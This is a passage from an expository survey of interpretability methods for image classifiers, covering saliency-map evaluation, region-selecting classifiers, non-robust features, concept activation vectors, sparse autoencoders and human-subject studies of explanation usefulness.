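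Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten randomly chosen layers. They scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after, so 1 means that no linear relation remains. Five explanation methods scored from 0.90 to nearly 1 on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and from 0.59 to 0.86 on the same architecture trained from scratch on photographs of pets.

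Scores for networks of different depths are harder to compare, because ten layers are about half of a ResNet-18 and a tenth of a ResNet-101. The noise problem may also affect comparisons between methods, because smooth maps tend to stay correlated more easily than speckled ones. Grad-CAM produces smooth maps and had the lowest score in most of the networks.

### Whether larger models give better maps

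Cedro and Chlebus mainly asked whether maps mark the relevant area better as networks grow. They tested 11 networks with 7 to 303 million parameters on photographs of pets, chest X-rays from COVID patients and chest X-rays with collapsed lungs. Each collection includes masks, drawn by people, that outline the animal or the diseased area. One measure takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains and reports the share that falls inside it. The other averages the share of positive scores inside the mask and the share of negative scores outside it.

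The 90 comparisons between network sizes produced 42 statistically significant differences, and the largest network came first in 11 of them. This is close to what we would expect if size didn't matter, because the largest would then come first in a quarter of the comparisons among four ResNets, a third of those among three DenseNets and half of those between two vision transformers. Most of the differences were also very small.

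The absolute values deserve more attention than the ranking. Randomly chosen pixels would fall inside the mask in proportion to its area, which gives a baseline for the first measure:

| Images | Average area of the mask | Share of top pixels inside it, all networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3% to 45.8% |
| COVID X-rays | 18.1% | 19.5% to 37.7% |
| Collapsed lungs | 1.4% | 0.9% to 3.3% |

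Many of the maps were barely better than random placement. On the second measure, the methods with positive and negative scores mostly stayed near 0.5, about what random scores would give. Yet the networks classified the pets and the COVID images almost perfectly, and they ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without 77% to 87% of the time.

Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the lung networks may rely on cues outside the marked area. The results are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the networks used the right area and the maps failed to show it. As with planted watermarks, distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what changes the model's output. The study shows fairly clearly that a network with 303 million parameters was not reliably easier to explain with these methods than one with 86 million.

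### Classifiers that receive only selected regions

Designers can restrict which pixels a classifier receives instead of estimating afterwards which ones mattered. Vandenhirtz and Vogt built P2P, a system with two networks. A program first divides the image into about 100 superpixels. One network gives each superpixel a probability of selection, and the system sets those below 0.5 to zero. The second network labels what remains. The two networks train together to label images correctly while keeping the selected area within a limit that varies randomly from image to image.

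Once trained, the system starts with a strict limit and relaxes it step by step until the classifier's highest probability reaches a chosen level. The number of pixels therefore depends on how much certainty the user demands. The level was 0.8 for ImageNet and 0.99 for the other collections. The table compares the system's accuracy, in percent, with that of the same type of classifier on whole images and on evenly spaced pixels. COCO-10 contains everyday photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

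| Photographs (average share kept) | Whole image | Evenly spaced pixels | Selected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20%) | 95.79 | 94.56 | 94.45 |
| COCO-10 (40%) | 89.36 | 86.79 | 89.53 |
| ImageNet-9 (30%) | 94.45 | 93.89 | 94.42 |
| ImageNet (50%) | 71.22 | 70.66 | 68.70 |

Selection barely lowered accuracy on two collections, but lowered it by a little over one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by 2.5 points on the full ImageNet, where the system also had to keep half the image. On ImageNet, evenly spaced pixels did better than selected regions. The share of pixels is therefore a poor measure of how informative an explanation is. A reader can't learn what the classifier relied on from a grid of dots that hides half the image, but with a few whole regions the reader can at least rule out the rest of the picture as direct evidence. On COCO-10, 47% of the selected area lay on the object,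 compared with 25% for a random selection, and on ImageNet-9 it was 69% compared with 39%.

It matters more whether the system removes a region than how the picture looks. COMET, another method in the comparison, dims unimportant pixels without deleting them. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks so that the supposedly unimportant parts stayed bright, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 70.90% to 69.70%. A dimmed region looks empty to a person, but its pixel values still differ from one another, and a network can use those differences.

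P2P sets unselected regions to exactly zero, so for a given selection their contents cannot affect the label. This is a stronger guarantee than any saliency map offers. However, the system as a whole still computes its decision from every pixel, because the selector and the program that draws the superpixels both process the whole image. A change in an unselected part of the background can alter which regions the system selects, and so change the label.

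The choice of which pixels to keep can also reveal the label. If a selector kept a patch of sky on the left for every cat and one on the right for every dog, the classifier could label the images perfectly from the patch's position, and the explanation would show only sky. Jethani and colleagues described this problem in 2021. Their method, REAL-X, trains the classifier on randomly masked images so that it can't learn such a code. REAL-X reached 69.08% on ImageNet, slightly above P2P, but did worse on the other three collections. P2P trains its two networks together and has no comparable safeguard. It tends to select the object, which makes a crude code unlikely, but the outline of the selected regions could still carry information that their contents don't.

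## Features that the network has learned

In most image classifiers, the last step is a linear model. If $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$ are the activations of the last hidden layer, the logit of a class is

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j f_j(x)$$

This is a linear model like the one for flat prices, with activations in place of floor area and age. The activations don't interact at this step, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply, because a linear function cannot rise near the image and fall further away. Scoring these activations instead of pixels therefore avoids most of the trouble with dividing up the logit. But the scores mean little until we know what each activation stands for, and they leave out how the network computed the activations from the pixels.

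### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier in the same form, as a weighted sum of features, where a feature is any function from the image to a number. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, and each feature rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, this means that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

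A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst change $\delta$ within some limit, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness.

A feature can be very useful to a classifier even if people can't see it. Suppose that 10,000 pixels are each one grey level brighter, on average, in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. Each pixel also has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 50. A single pixel then identifies the animal correctly 50.4% of the time. The sum of the pixels differs by 10,000 between the classes on average and has a standard deviation of 5,000, so a threshold halfway between the two averages is right 84% of the time. Darkening every pixel by one grey level would give the average dog the same sum as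 the average cat, but people wouldn't notice the change. Noise in real photographs is not independent, so the numbers would differ, but a classifier could still rely on a sum like this. A saliency map would then give each of the 10,000 pixels a small score, and a reader would not see a recognisable pattern.

The experiment with relabelled images showed that classifiers learn from patterns people miss. In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until the last hidden layer of an ordinary network responded to each one almost as it did to a second photograph, then gave each altered image the second photograph's label. The altered images still looked more like the starting photographs, but a new classifier trained on them reached good accuracy on ordinary test images. This also worked when the new classifier had a different architecture, so the images did not merely encode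 the first network's weights.

The features a network uses need not be the ones people use. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods which favour sensible-looking explanations can hide features that matter to the model, and that explanations which are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people require changes to training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes that these patterns are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained networks on them in several ways. Networks trained with labels on the non-robust images kept 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with the original photographs. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and need no labels, kept only 14.1%. On the robust images, the networks trained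 with labels kept 88.0% and the diffusion models 86.1%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

Their results are good evidence that the patterns carry little general information about images. The results matter less for explaining a classifier trained with labels, which can still rely on such shortcuts. A different objection is that some altered images fool a network without using any predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such cases exist. An invisible change that flips a label is therefore not enough to show that a feature is involved, and the argument made by Ilyas and colleagues rests on the new classifiers that learned from the altered images.

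### Channels and positions in a hidden layer

Olah and colleagues picture the grids that a convolutional layer puts out as stacked into a cube, with two directions for the position in the image and one for the channel, meaning the filter. Each number in the cube is the activation of one neuron. They score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient:

$$a_{p,c} = h_{p,c}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{p,c}}$$

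where $p$ is the position and $c$ the channel. Adding up the scores at each position gives a coarse heatmap, and adding up the scores in each channel gives one number per detector. An analyst can then ask whether a floppy ear detected at some position mattered for "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel did.

Channel scores deal with the problem of the cat that moves between photographs. In that example, the ear's two locations each averaged a misleading 0.1. An ear channel can respond to the ear in either place, so its total is 0.2 in each photograph and its average is also 0.2. We can therefore build a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each channel. A column means the same thing in every row as long as its channel responds to the same thing in every photograph.

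Opposing contributions can also cancel in the totals. If an ear channel adds 3 to the score at some position and a ball channel subtracts 3 there, the heatmap is blank at that position. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, found such cases for a curve-detecting neuron, which some images both strongly excited and strongly inhibited at a single position.

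Scoring every neuron separately would avoid this, but GoogLeNet, the network that Olah and colleagues studied, has tens of thousands of neurons. Olah and colleagues used matrix factorisation to find a small number of groups of neurons that tend to be active together. This makes the explanation short enough to read, but they calculate the groups for one image, and those groups would not work well for another, so the gain from using channels is lost. The groups also depend on whether the factorisation should reproduce the activations, the gradients or the scores, and for Olah and colleagues that choice depends on the purpose of the display.

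Sums of scores over a hidden layer seem to track the logit more closely than sums over the pixels. Hamblin and colleagues multiplied each activation in a layer by its gradient, added up the products, and compared the sum with the logit, for 20 randomly chosen logits and all the ImageNet validation photographs. The correlation was close to perfect for most hidden layers and far lower for the pixels. This is plausible for networks made of weighted sums and $\max(0,z)$ units, because the gap between the logit and the sum then comes entirely from the constants that later layers add, and few of those remain to be added near the output.

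Olah and colleagues argued that attribution between neighbouring layers is well founded because the mapping is essentially linear. The correlations support this claim only partly, because a correct total can still be divided wrongly, and Hamblin and colleagues found that batch normalisation disrupts even the total.

### What a zero activation means

Activation times gradient still uses a baseline, because it compares each activation with zero. After a $\max(0,z)$ unit, zero means that the unit did not detect its feature. Zero activation is therefore a better candidate for absence than a black pixel, since the object itself may be black.

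But many detectors respond a little to almost everything. Suppose an ear detector has a weight of 0.5 in the last layer, an activation of 4 in this photograph and an average activation of 3 over the dataset. A snout detector has a weight of 1, an activation of 1.5 and an average of 0. The ear contributes 2 points and the snout 1.5 if we measure each activation from zero. If we measure each from its average activation instead, the ear contributes 0.5 and the snout still 1.5, so the ranking reverses. This happens even though the model is exactly linear here, and the construction year caused the same difficulty in the table of flats.

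The activations passed between layers of a vision transformer can be negative, and zero has no special meaning. Setting some of them to zero may also produce a combination that no photograph would.

### Concepts defined by example images

The user can also start from a human concept and look for it inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed concept activation vectors for this. To find out whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst proceeds as follows:

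1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For one class, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations $f_l(x)$ in some layer $l$.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra logit $h$ changes as the activations move in that direction: $S(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$
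5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

For two neurons with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a gradient of $(2, -1)$, the sensitivity is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 0.4$. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score for stripes is 0.9.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for dots in the zebra class.

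They also tested the method on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and replaced a varying share of the captions with random words. They then estimated how much each network relied on the picture from its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, this accuracy stayed high whatever the share of wrong captions, and the picture's score was also high. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

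The scores suggested a fault in a classifier for diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it often confused the two grades. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want to tell the model to give this sign less weight. The scores are more specific than a heatmap of the same eye, which could mark the aneurysms but not name them.

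The score uses only the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a perfect 1. Because it measures sensitivity, the score can also miss a concept whose effect has levelled off, as any gradient can. The direction depends on the comparison pictures, which partly play the role of the baseline. For example, separating stripes from dots and meshes gives a different direction from separating stripes from random photographs.

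Location can matter here too, because Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional network's layer into one long list, which gives the linear classifier a separate weight for each channel at each position. This should do little harm for textures that fill the picture, but if a small object always appears in the same corner of the example pictures, the direction may partly reflect that corner.

A more basic problem is that the network may not compute the concept at all. A linear classifier can often separate two sets of pictures by some other difference between them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports that the concepts in common collections of examples are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a "bedside lamp" is harder for a network to recognise than a "bedroom", the network probably doesn't recognise the bedroom by the lamp.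 The paper recommends using only concepts that are easy to learn. Even then, the analyst has to think of the concept beforehand, and nobody would have collected example pictures for the diffuse brightness pattern of the dogs.

### Single neurons and mixtures of neurons

Taking the units from the network avoids that problem, and the simplest candidate is the neuron. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) offers evidence for this choice. The method compares the image regions where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled with a concept, and counts the neuron as a detector of that concept if the two overlap enough. The experimenters then applied a random rotation to a layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which made each new unit a mixture of the old neurons. A rotation loses no information, but the number of distinct concepts detected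 fell by 80%. Individual neurons are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them, at least for the labelled concepts.

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found some in GoogLeNet that respond to both cats and cars. Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most, which can hide its other responses. A neuron labelled "cat" may have most of its effect on the network when it responds to other images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its effect on the network, and that the inputs that produce its lower activations are often very different.

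If neurons mix meanings, well-chosen combinations of neurons may make better features. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation in the activations as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of the rest. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation, while accounting for the same share with neurons took the 2,782 that varied most. In most layers, removing the components with the most variation also reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the most variation.

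The comparison of 42 components with 2,782 neurons was certain to favour the components, because they are constructed to capture the most variation possible for a given number of directions at right angles. The size of the gap does show that the neurons vary together. Removing units is a better test, but it also favours the components, because removing 42 of them erases 80% of the variation, while removing 42 neurons erases very little.

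How much a component varies is also an imperfect guide to its importance. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) examined a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the second half of the network, the principal components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variation. In intermediate layers, some components with little variation held information that helped a classifier.

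Earlier, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, had tried such methods on a layer whose properties they already knew. They built a bank of 28 filters for striped edges that differed only in frequency, angle and phase, which determines whether an edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Independent component analysis, which does not force its directions to be at right angles, recovered all three. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Olah and colleagues used for their groups, recovered none. Dey and colleagues judged whether a method had recovered a property by looking at pictures, and they warn of confirmation bias. Even so, the methods gave different results on an extremely simple layer, and in an ordinary network researchers have no known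 answer to check them against.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Principal components can never outnumber the neurons. A network may nevertheless represent more features than it has neurons if few of them occur in the same image, an arrangement called superposition. Sparse autoencoders look for these features. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe the standard form. For a list of activations $h$ with $d$ entries, the autoencoder computes amounts $z$ of $m$ dictionary items, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and uses them to rebuild $h$. Leaving out the constants, this is

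$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h), \qquad \hat h = W_d z$$

and training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second pushes most of the amounts to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

For example, suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three things, an ear, a wheel and grass, as directions 120 degrees apart:

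$$d_{\text{ear}} = (1,\,0), \quad d_{\text{wheel}} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_{\text{grass}} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The value of neuron 1 changes with all three, so it has no single meaning. A photograph with a wheel of strength 2 gives the activations $(-1, 1.73)$. If the encoder uses the same three directions, their dot products with the activations are about $-1$, 2 and $-1$. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only an amount of 2 for the wheel. The dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly from this amount, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.2. An amount of 1.95 would lower the loss to 0.1975, so the penalty makes amounts slightly too small.

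The encoder works well only when the three things rarely appear together. When an ear and a wheel both appear with strength 2, the activations are $(1, 1.73)$ and the encoder outputs an amount of 1 for each, half the true value.

The same example shows how scores for neurons can mislead. Suppose a later unit detects grass, and the photograph shows only the wheel. Neuron 1 adds 0.5 and neuron 2 subtracts 1.5, so the unit's sum is $-1$ and it stays inactive. Judging by the neuron scores, there seems to be some evidence for grass and more against it, though the picture contains no grass. Hamblin and colleagues warn that this effect of superposition looks just like a genuine conflict between evidence for and against a feature. The dictionary attributes the whole $-1$ to the wheel, which is easier to understand.

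Like a channel, a dictionary item can keep its meaning wherever it appears, because the autoencoder uses the same dictionary at every position. With the right dictionary, an analyst can collect an item's scores over many photographs even if the object it represents, such as a wheel, is in a different place in each.

### Whether there is a right dictionary

Suppose that whiskers and stripes correspond to two directions at right angles, and that tabby cats have whiskers of amount 3 and stripes of amount 4. If the dictionary has one item for each, the penalty is $7\lambda$. A single item for the combination, in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, represents the same activations with an amount of 5, so the penalty is $5\lambda$. If tabbies are common and the dictionary has room, training may add an item for "whiskers with stripes" because it lowers the penalty.

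The scores change with the dictionary, even though the network stays the same. If the gradient of the cat logit is $(1, 0.5)$, the whiskers score 3 and the stripes score 2 with the small dictionary. With the larger one, the combined item scores all 5 and the whiskers score zero. Merging pixels into a region caused a similar problem.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in language models. They moved items from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary was incomplete. Others could only replace items that were already there. The researchers also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the items of the large dictionary and found that these were not elementary. An item for Einstein, for instance, broke down into items related to being a scientist,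 being famous and Germany. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Training the same autoencoder again also gives different items. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items for one layer of a language model, using the same data but different random starting points. They reported in 2025 that the dictionaries shared only about 30% of their items.

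For vision models, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). An ordinary dictionary item can point in any direction, including one in which the network's activations never lie. They instead build every item $d_k$ as a weighted average of activations $a_i$ from real images:

$$d_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, a_i, \qquad w_{ki} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_{ki} = 1$$

A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average, so the dictionary can rebuild the activations about as well as an ordinary one. Fel and colleagues report that repeated training runs then produce much more similar dictionaries.

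Stability between runs removes a serious practical obstacle, since an explanation that changes with the random seed is of little use. But it can't show that the network computes with the items in the dictionary, because a method that returned the same fixed dictionary for every network would also be perfectly stable. The user still chooses the number of items and the images used to compute the averages.

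Other ways of choosing directions remain competitive with sparse autoencoders. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) grouped activations by direction with k-means, an old and simple clustering method, and measured how similar the images that most excited each direction were. The k-means directions scored highest, with an average of $-0.0159$. The best of the other methods, which included a sparse autoencoder, scored $-0.0188$. It is hard to judge how much that difference matters in practice, and similar-looking images don't prove that a direction affects the network's decision.

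I think the dispute over canonical units is a bigger problem for scores than for learned features. Several descriptions of a photograph can be correct at once, such as a cat, a tabby, or whiskers and stripes. But a statement that whiskers contributed 3 points is incomplete unless we also name the dictionary, just as a pixel's score is incomplete without the baseline. An experiment that changes the activations along a chosen direction and records the output has less of this problem, because its result does not depend on what else the dictionary contains.

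### From learned features back to pixels

A learned feature has no fixed place in the image, so showing what activated it requires a map. For a convolutional layer, the natural map marks the positions where the feature is active. In a vision transformer, such a map can mislead because attention mixes information from distant patches in the early layers.

Kim, Han and Kwak trained sparse autoencoders on the image part of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. One feature, which they label "Despair", was most active on a patch of background but was driven by a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They therefore pair each internal vector, meaning all the activations at one position, with a map of the pixels or patches that drive it.

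For convolutional networks, they build the map layer by layer. Suppose that a vector $v$ is the sum of contributions $\hat v_i$ from positions in the layer below. The share of position $i$ is

$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat v_i \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

These shares add up to 1. If one position contributes $(3, 0)$ and another $(0, 4)$, then $v = (3, 4)$ and the shares are $9/25$ and $16/25$. The map for $v$ is the average of the maps below it, weighted by these shares, and the map for a pixel is the pixel itself. The sum of the last layer's maps, weighted by their contribution to a class, is a saliency map for the decision.

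Kim, Han and Kwak tested such maps on 752 ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. One of their measures was faithfulness to the network, for which higher is better:

| Map | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, 7 by 7 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| Their method, 28 by 28 | 0.206 | 0.142 |
| Their method, every pixel | 0.069 | 0.082 |
| Plain gradients, every pixel | 0.093 | 0.063 |
| Integrated Gradients, every pixel | −0.017 | −0.016 |

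The paper emphasises that the 28 by 28 version had the best value of all the methods compared. The third row is more relevant to the choice of unit. When the same method went from blocks of eight by eight pixels to single pixels, it lost two thirds of its faithfulness on VGG16 and over two fifths on ResNet50. Coarse maps may score better on this measure for other reasons, such as noise averaging out, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that smoothing can recover a regional pattern from unreliable pixel scores.

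An experiment on the transformer tested whether attribution maps identify the patches that activate a dictionary item. It started with a blank image, restored patches in the order of their scores, and measured how quickly the item became active again. Attribution maps generally did better than restoring the patches where the item was most active, though the margin depended on the attribution method. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention did best, with Integrated Gradients close behind.

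Tracing a feature back to the image is thus also pixel or patch attribution, but it explains the activation of a dictionary item instead of a logit. It still needs a rule for dividing credit, and testing it still needs a filler for the covered regions. The task may be somewhat easier than explaining "cat" when the item is closer to the image, such as one for armour or the colour green. Other items are as far from single patches as any class is. For example, one item in a late layer responds to groups of three. Its maps marked three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The item has a recognisable meaning across the three photographs, but how much each object contributed to the "three" depends entirely on the rule for sharing credit, because covering any one of them would leave two.

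## What people can do with each kind of explanation

A dictionary item that responds to groups of three is easy to recognise, but recognising it may not help anyone predict what the network will do. Experiments with people measure an explanation's usefulness, which is how well someone can do a task with it. This is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation is true of the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes how an explanation can have one property without the other. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody can understand it. A map that only encoded the predicted class, such as a green square for cats and a red one for dogs, would let people name every prediction without learning how the network works.

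Pictures can also make people feel that they understand something when they don't. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that the field relies too much on this feeling. One of their examples, taken from Ferenc Huszár, is a neuron that responds to random noise. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that excite the neuron most. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition but turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and to test explanations on people. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up this standard and finds that methods that intervene inside a network meet it better, though their hypotheses tend to be only weakly or moderately falsifiable.

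### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the test, so maps could not raise scores by revealing the answer. One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without the classifier, to control for the possibility that seeing any map makes people more attentive.

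Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per group. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous areas (no model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
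| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, so knowing where to look almost solves the task. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%. The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so they had to rely on finer clues such as veins and edges. The last task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused, and no map helped.

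On the leaves, the three methods with a significant benefit all score single pixels, while Grad-CAM and occlusion, which mark broader areas, did best on the huskies and wolves. But Grad-CAM and occlusion scored only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than those three on the leaves. That difference is too small to rank the methods, so the results don't show that the unit of explanation should match the size of the clue. People also look at the pattern of the whole map, so their success doesn't show that any single pixel's score is right.

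Colin and colleagues suggest that attribution maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map can mark an ear without showing whether the ear's pointed tip or its width mattered. The study supports this explanation with the finding that maps were less useful when the marked areas looked more alike in the two classes. But it used only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could explain this result.

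They also found no sign that maps with better deletion scores were more useful. If anything, the relation was slightly negative. Researchers therefore can't use deletion scores to predict usefulness. Faithfulness may still matter, though, because a correct map can do badly on the deletion test, as the starfish example showed.

Success on the prediction task also doesn't establish that a map is faithful. Suppose people learn the rule "snow means wolf" from a map, while the network responds to overall brightness. If snowy photographs are bright, people will predict its answers well with the wrong rule. Likewise, people may have failed on foxes because they couldn't use the maps, even if the maps were faithful. Earlier studies had also found little benefit. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2017 experiment in which heatmaps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures,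 and a 2020 experiment in which heatmaps helped only weakly with new images.

### Checking a prediction

Someone who uses a classifier may care more about noticing its mistakes than predicting its answers. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could notice mistakes in 19 studies with 50 participants each, using Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs. In most of the studies, participants did not see the class names, so they could not rely on what they already knew.

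In one task, participants saw a model's prediction with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Across all the methods, they accepted between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, and people may accept most predictions even without them.

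In the other main task, participants saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Participants also had to identify the class the classifier had chosen, and they did so for 53.6% of its wrong predictions. The maps therefore helped them identify the classifier's choice but gave them almost no help in finding the right answer. A map can faithfully describe a classifier's mistake without containing a clue to the correct class, but such a map doesn't help a user who wants to catch the mistake.

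BagNet's explanations are faithful but hard to read. The model makes a heatmap for each class, adds up the values in each one and predicts the class with the highest sum. Participants identified the predicted class only 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the heatmaps for competing classes look alike. ProtoTree has a similar problem. Its measure of similarity between image parts had a correlation of only 0.06 with participants' judgments.

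Even so, people liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a classifier without them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses.

The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree also depend on how the researchers presented the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and separated the training patches by class, so participants did not follow the process that the classifiers use. Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified both explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The scores may therefore understate how well the original methods work because participants could not follow the classifiers' process, but may also overstate it because the full explanations are harder to use.

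*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which 200 people guessed from a heatmap which class a model was focusing on. The experiment compared standard heatmaps with versions that included a proposed correction. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers included one map that closely matched an object's outline. Maps like this tend to score well on the task regardless of what the model relied on.

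### Predicting what a unit responds to

Researchers can show people the photographs that activate a neuron or channel most. They can also show a feature visualisation, a synthetic image that starts as noise and changes step by step to increase the activation. In principle, synthetic images can separate things that occur together in photographs. For instance, they could show that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face.

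Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can use feature visualizations to predict how covering part of a photograph changes a channel's activation. They chose photographs that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

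Five groups of 50 people took the test. Four groups saw different reference images for the channel: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch. The fifth saw no reference images and was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The group with synthetic images reached 67%, and the other three groups with reference images reached 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the participants.

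The reference images helped a little, but synthetic images had no advantage over photographs. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have given 63%. The task has a right answer, found by measuring the channel, unlike a question about whether an image looks meaningful. But when people do poorly, we can't tell whether the images were uninformative or people misread informative ones.

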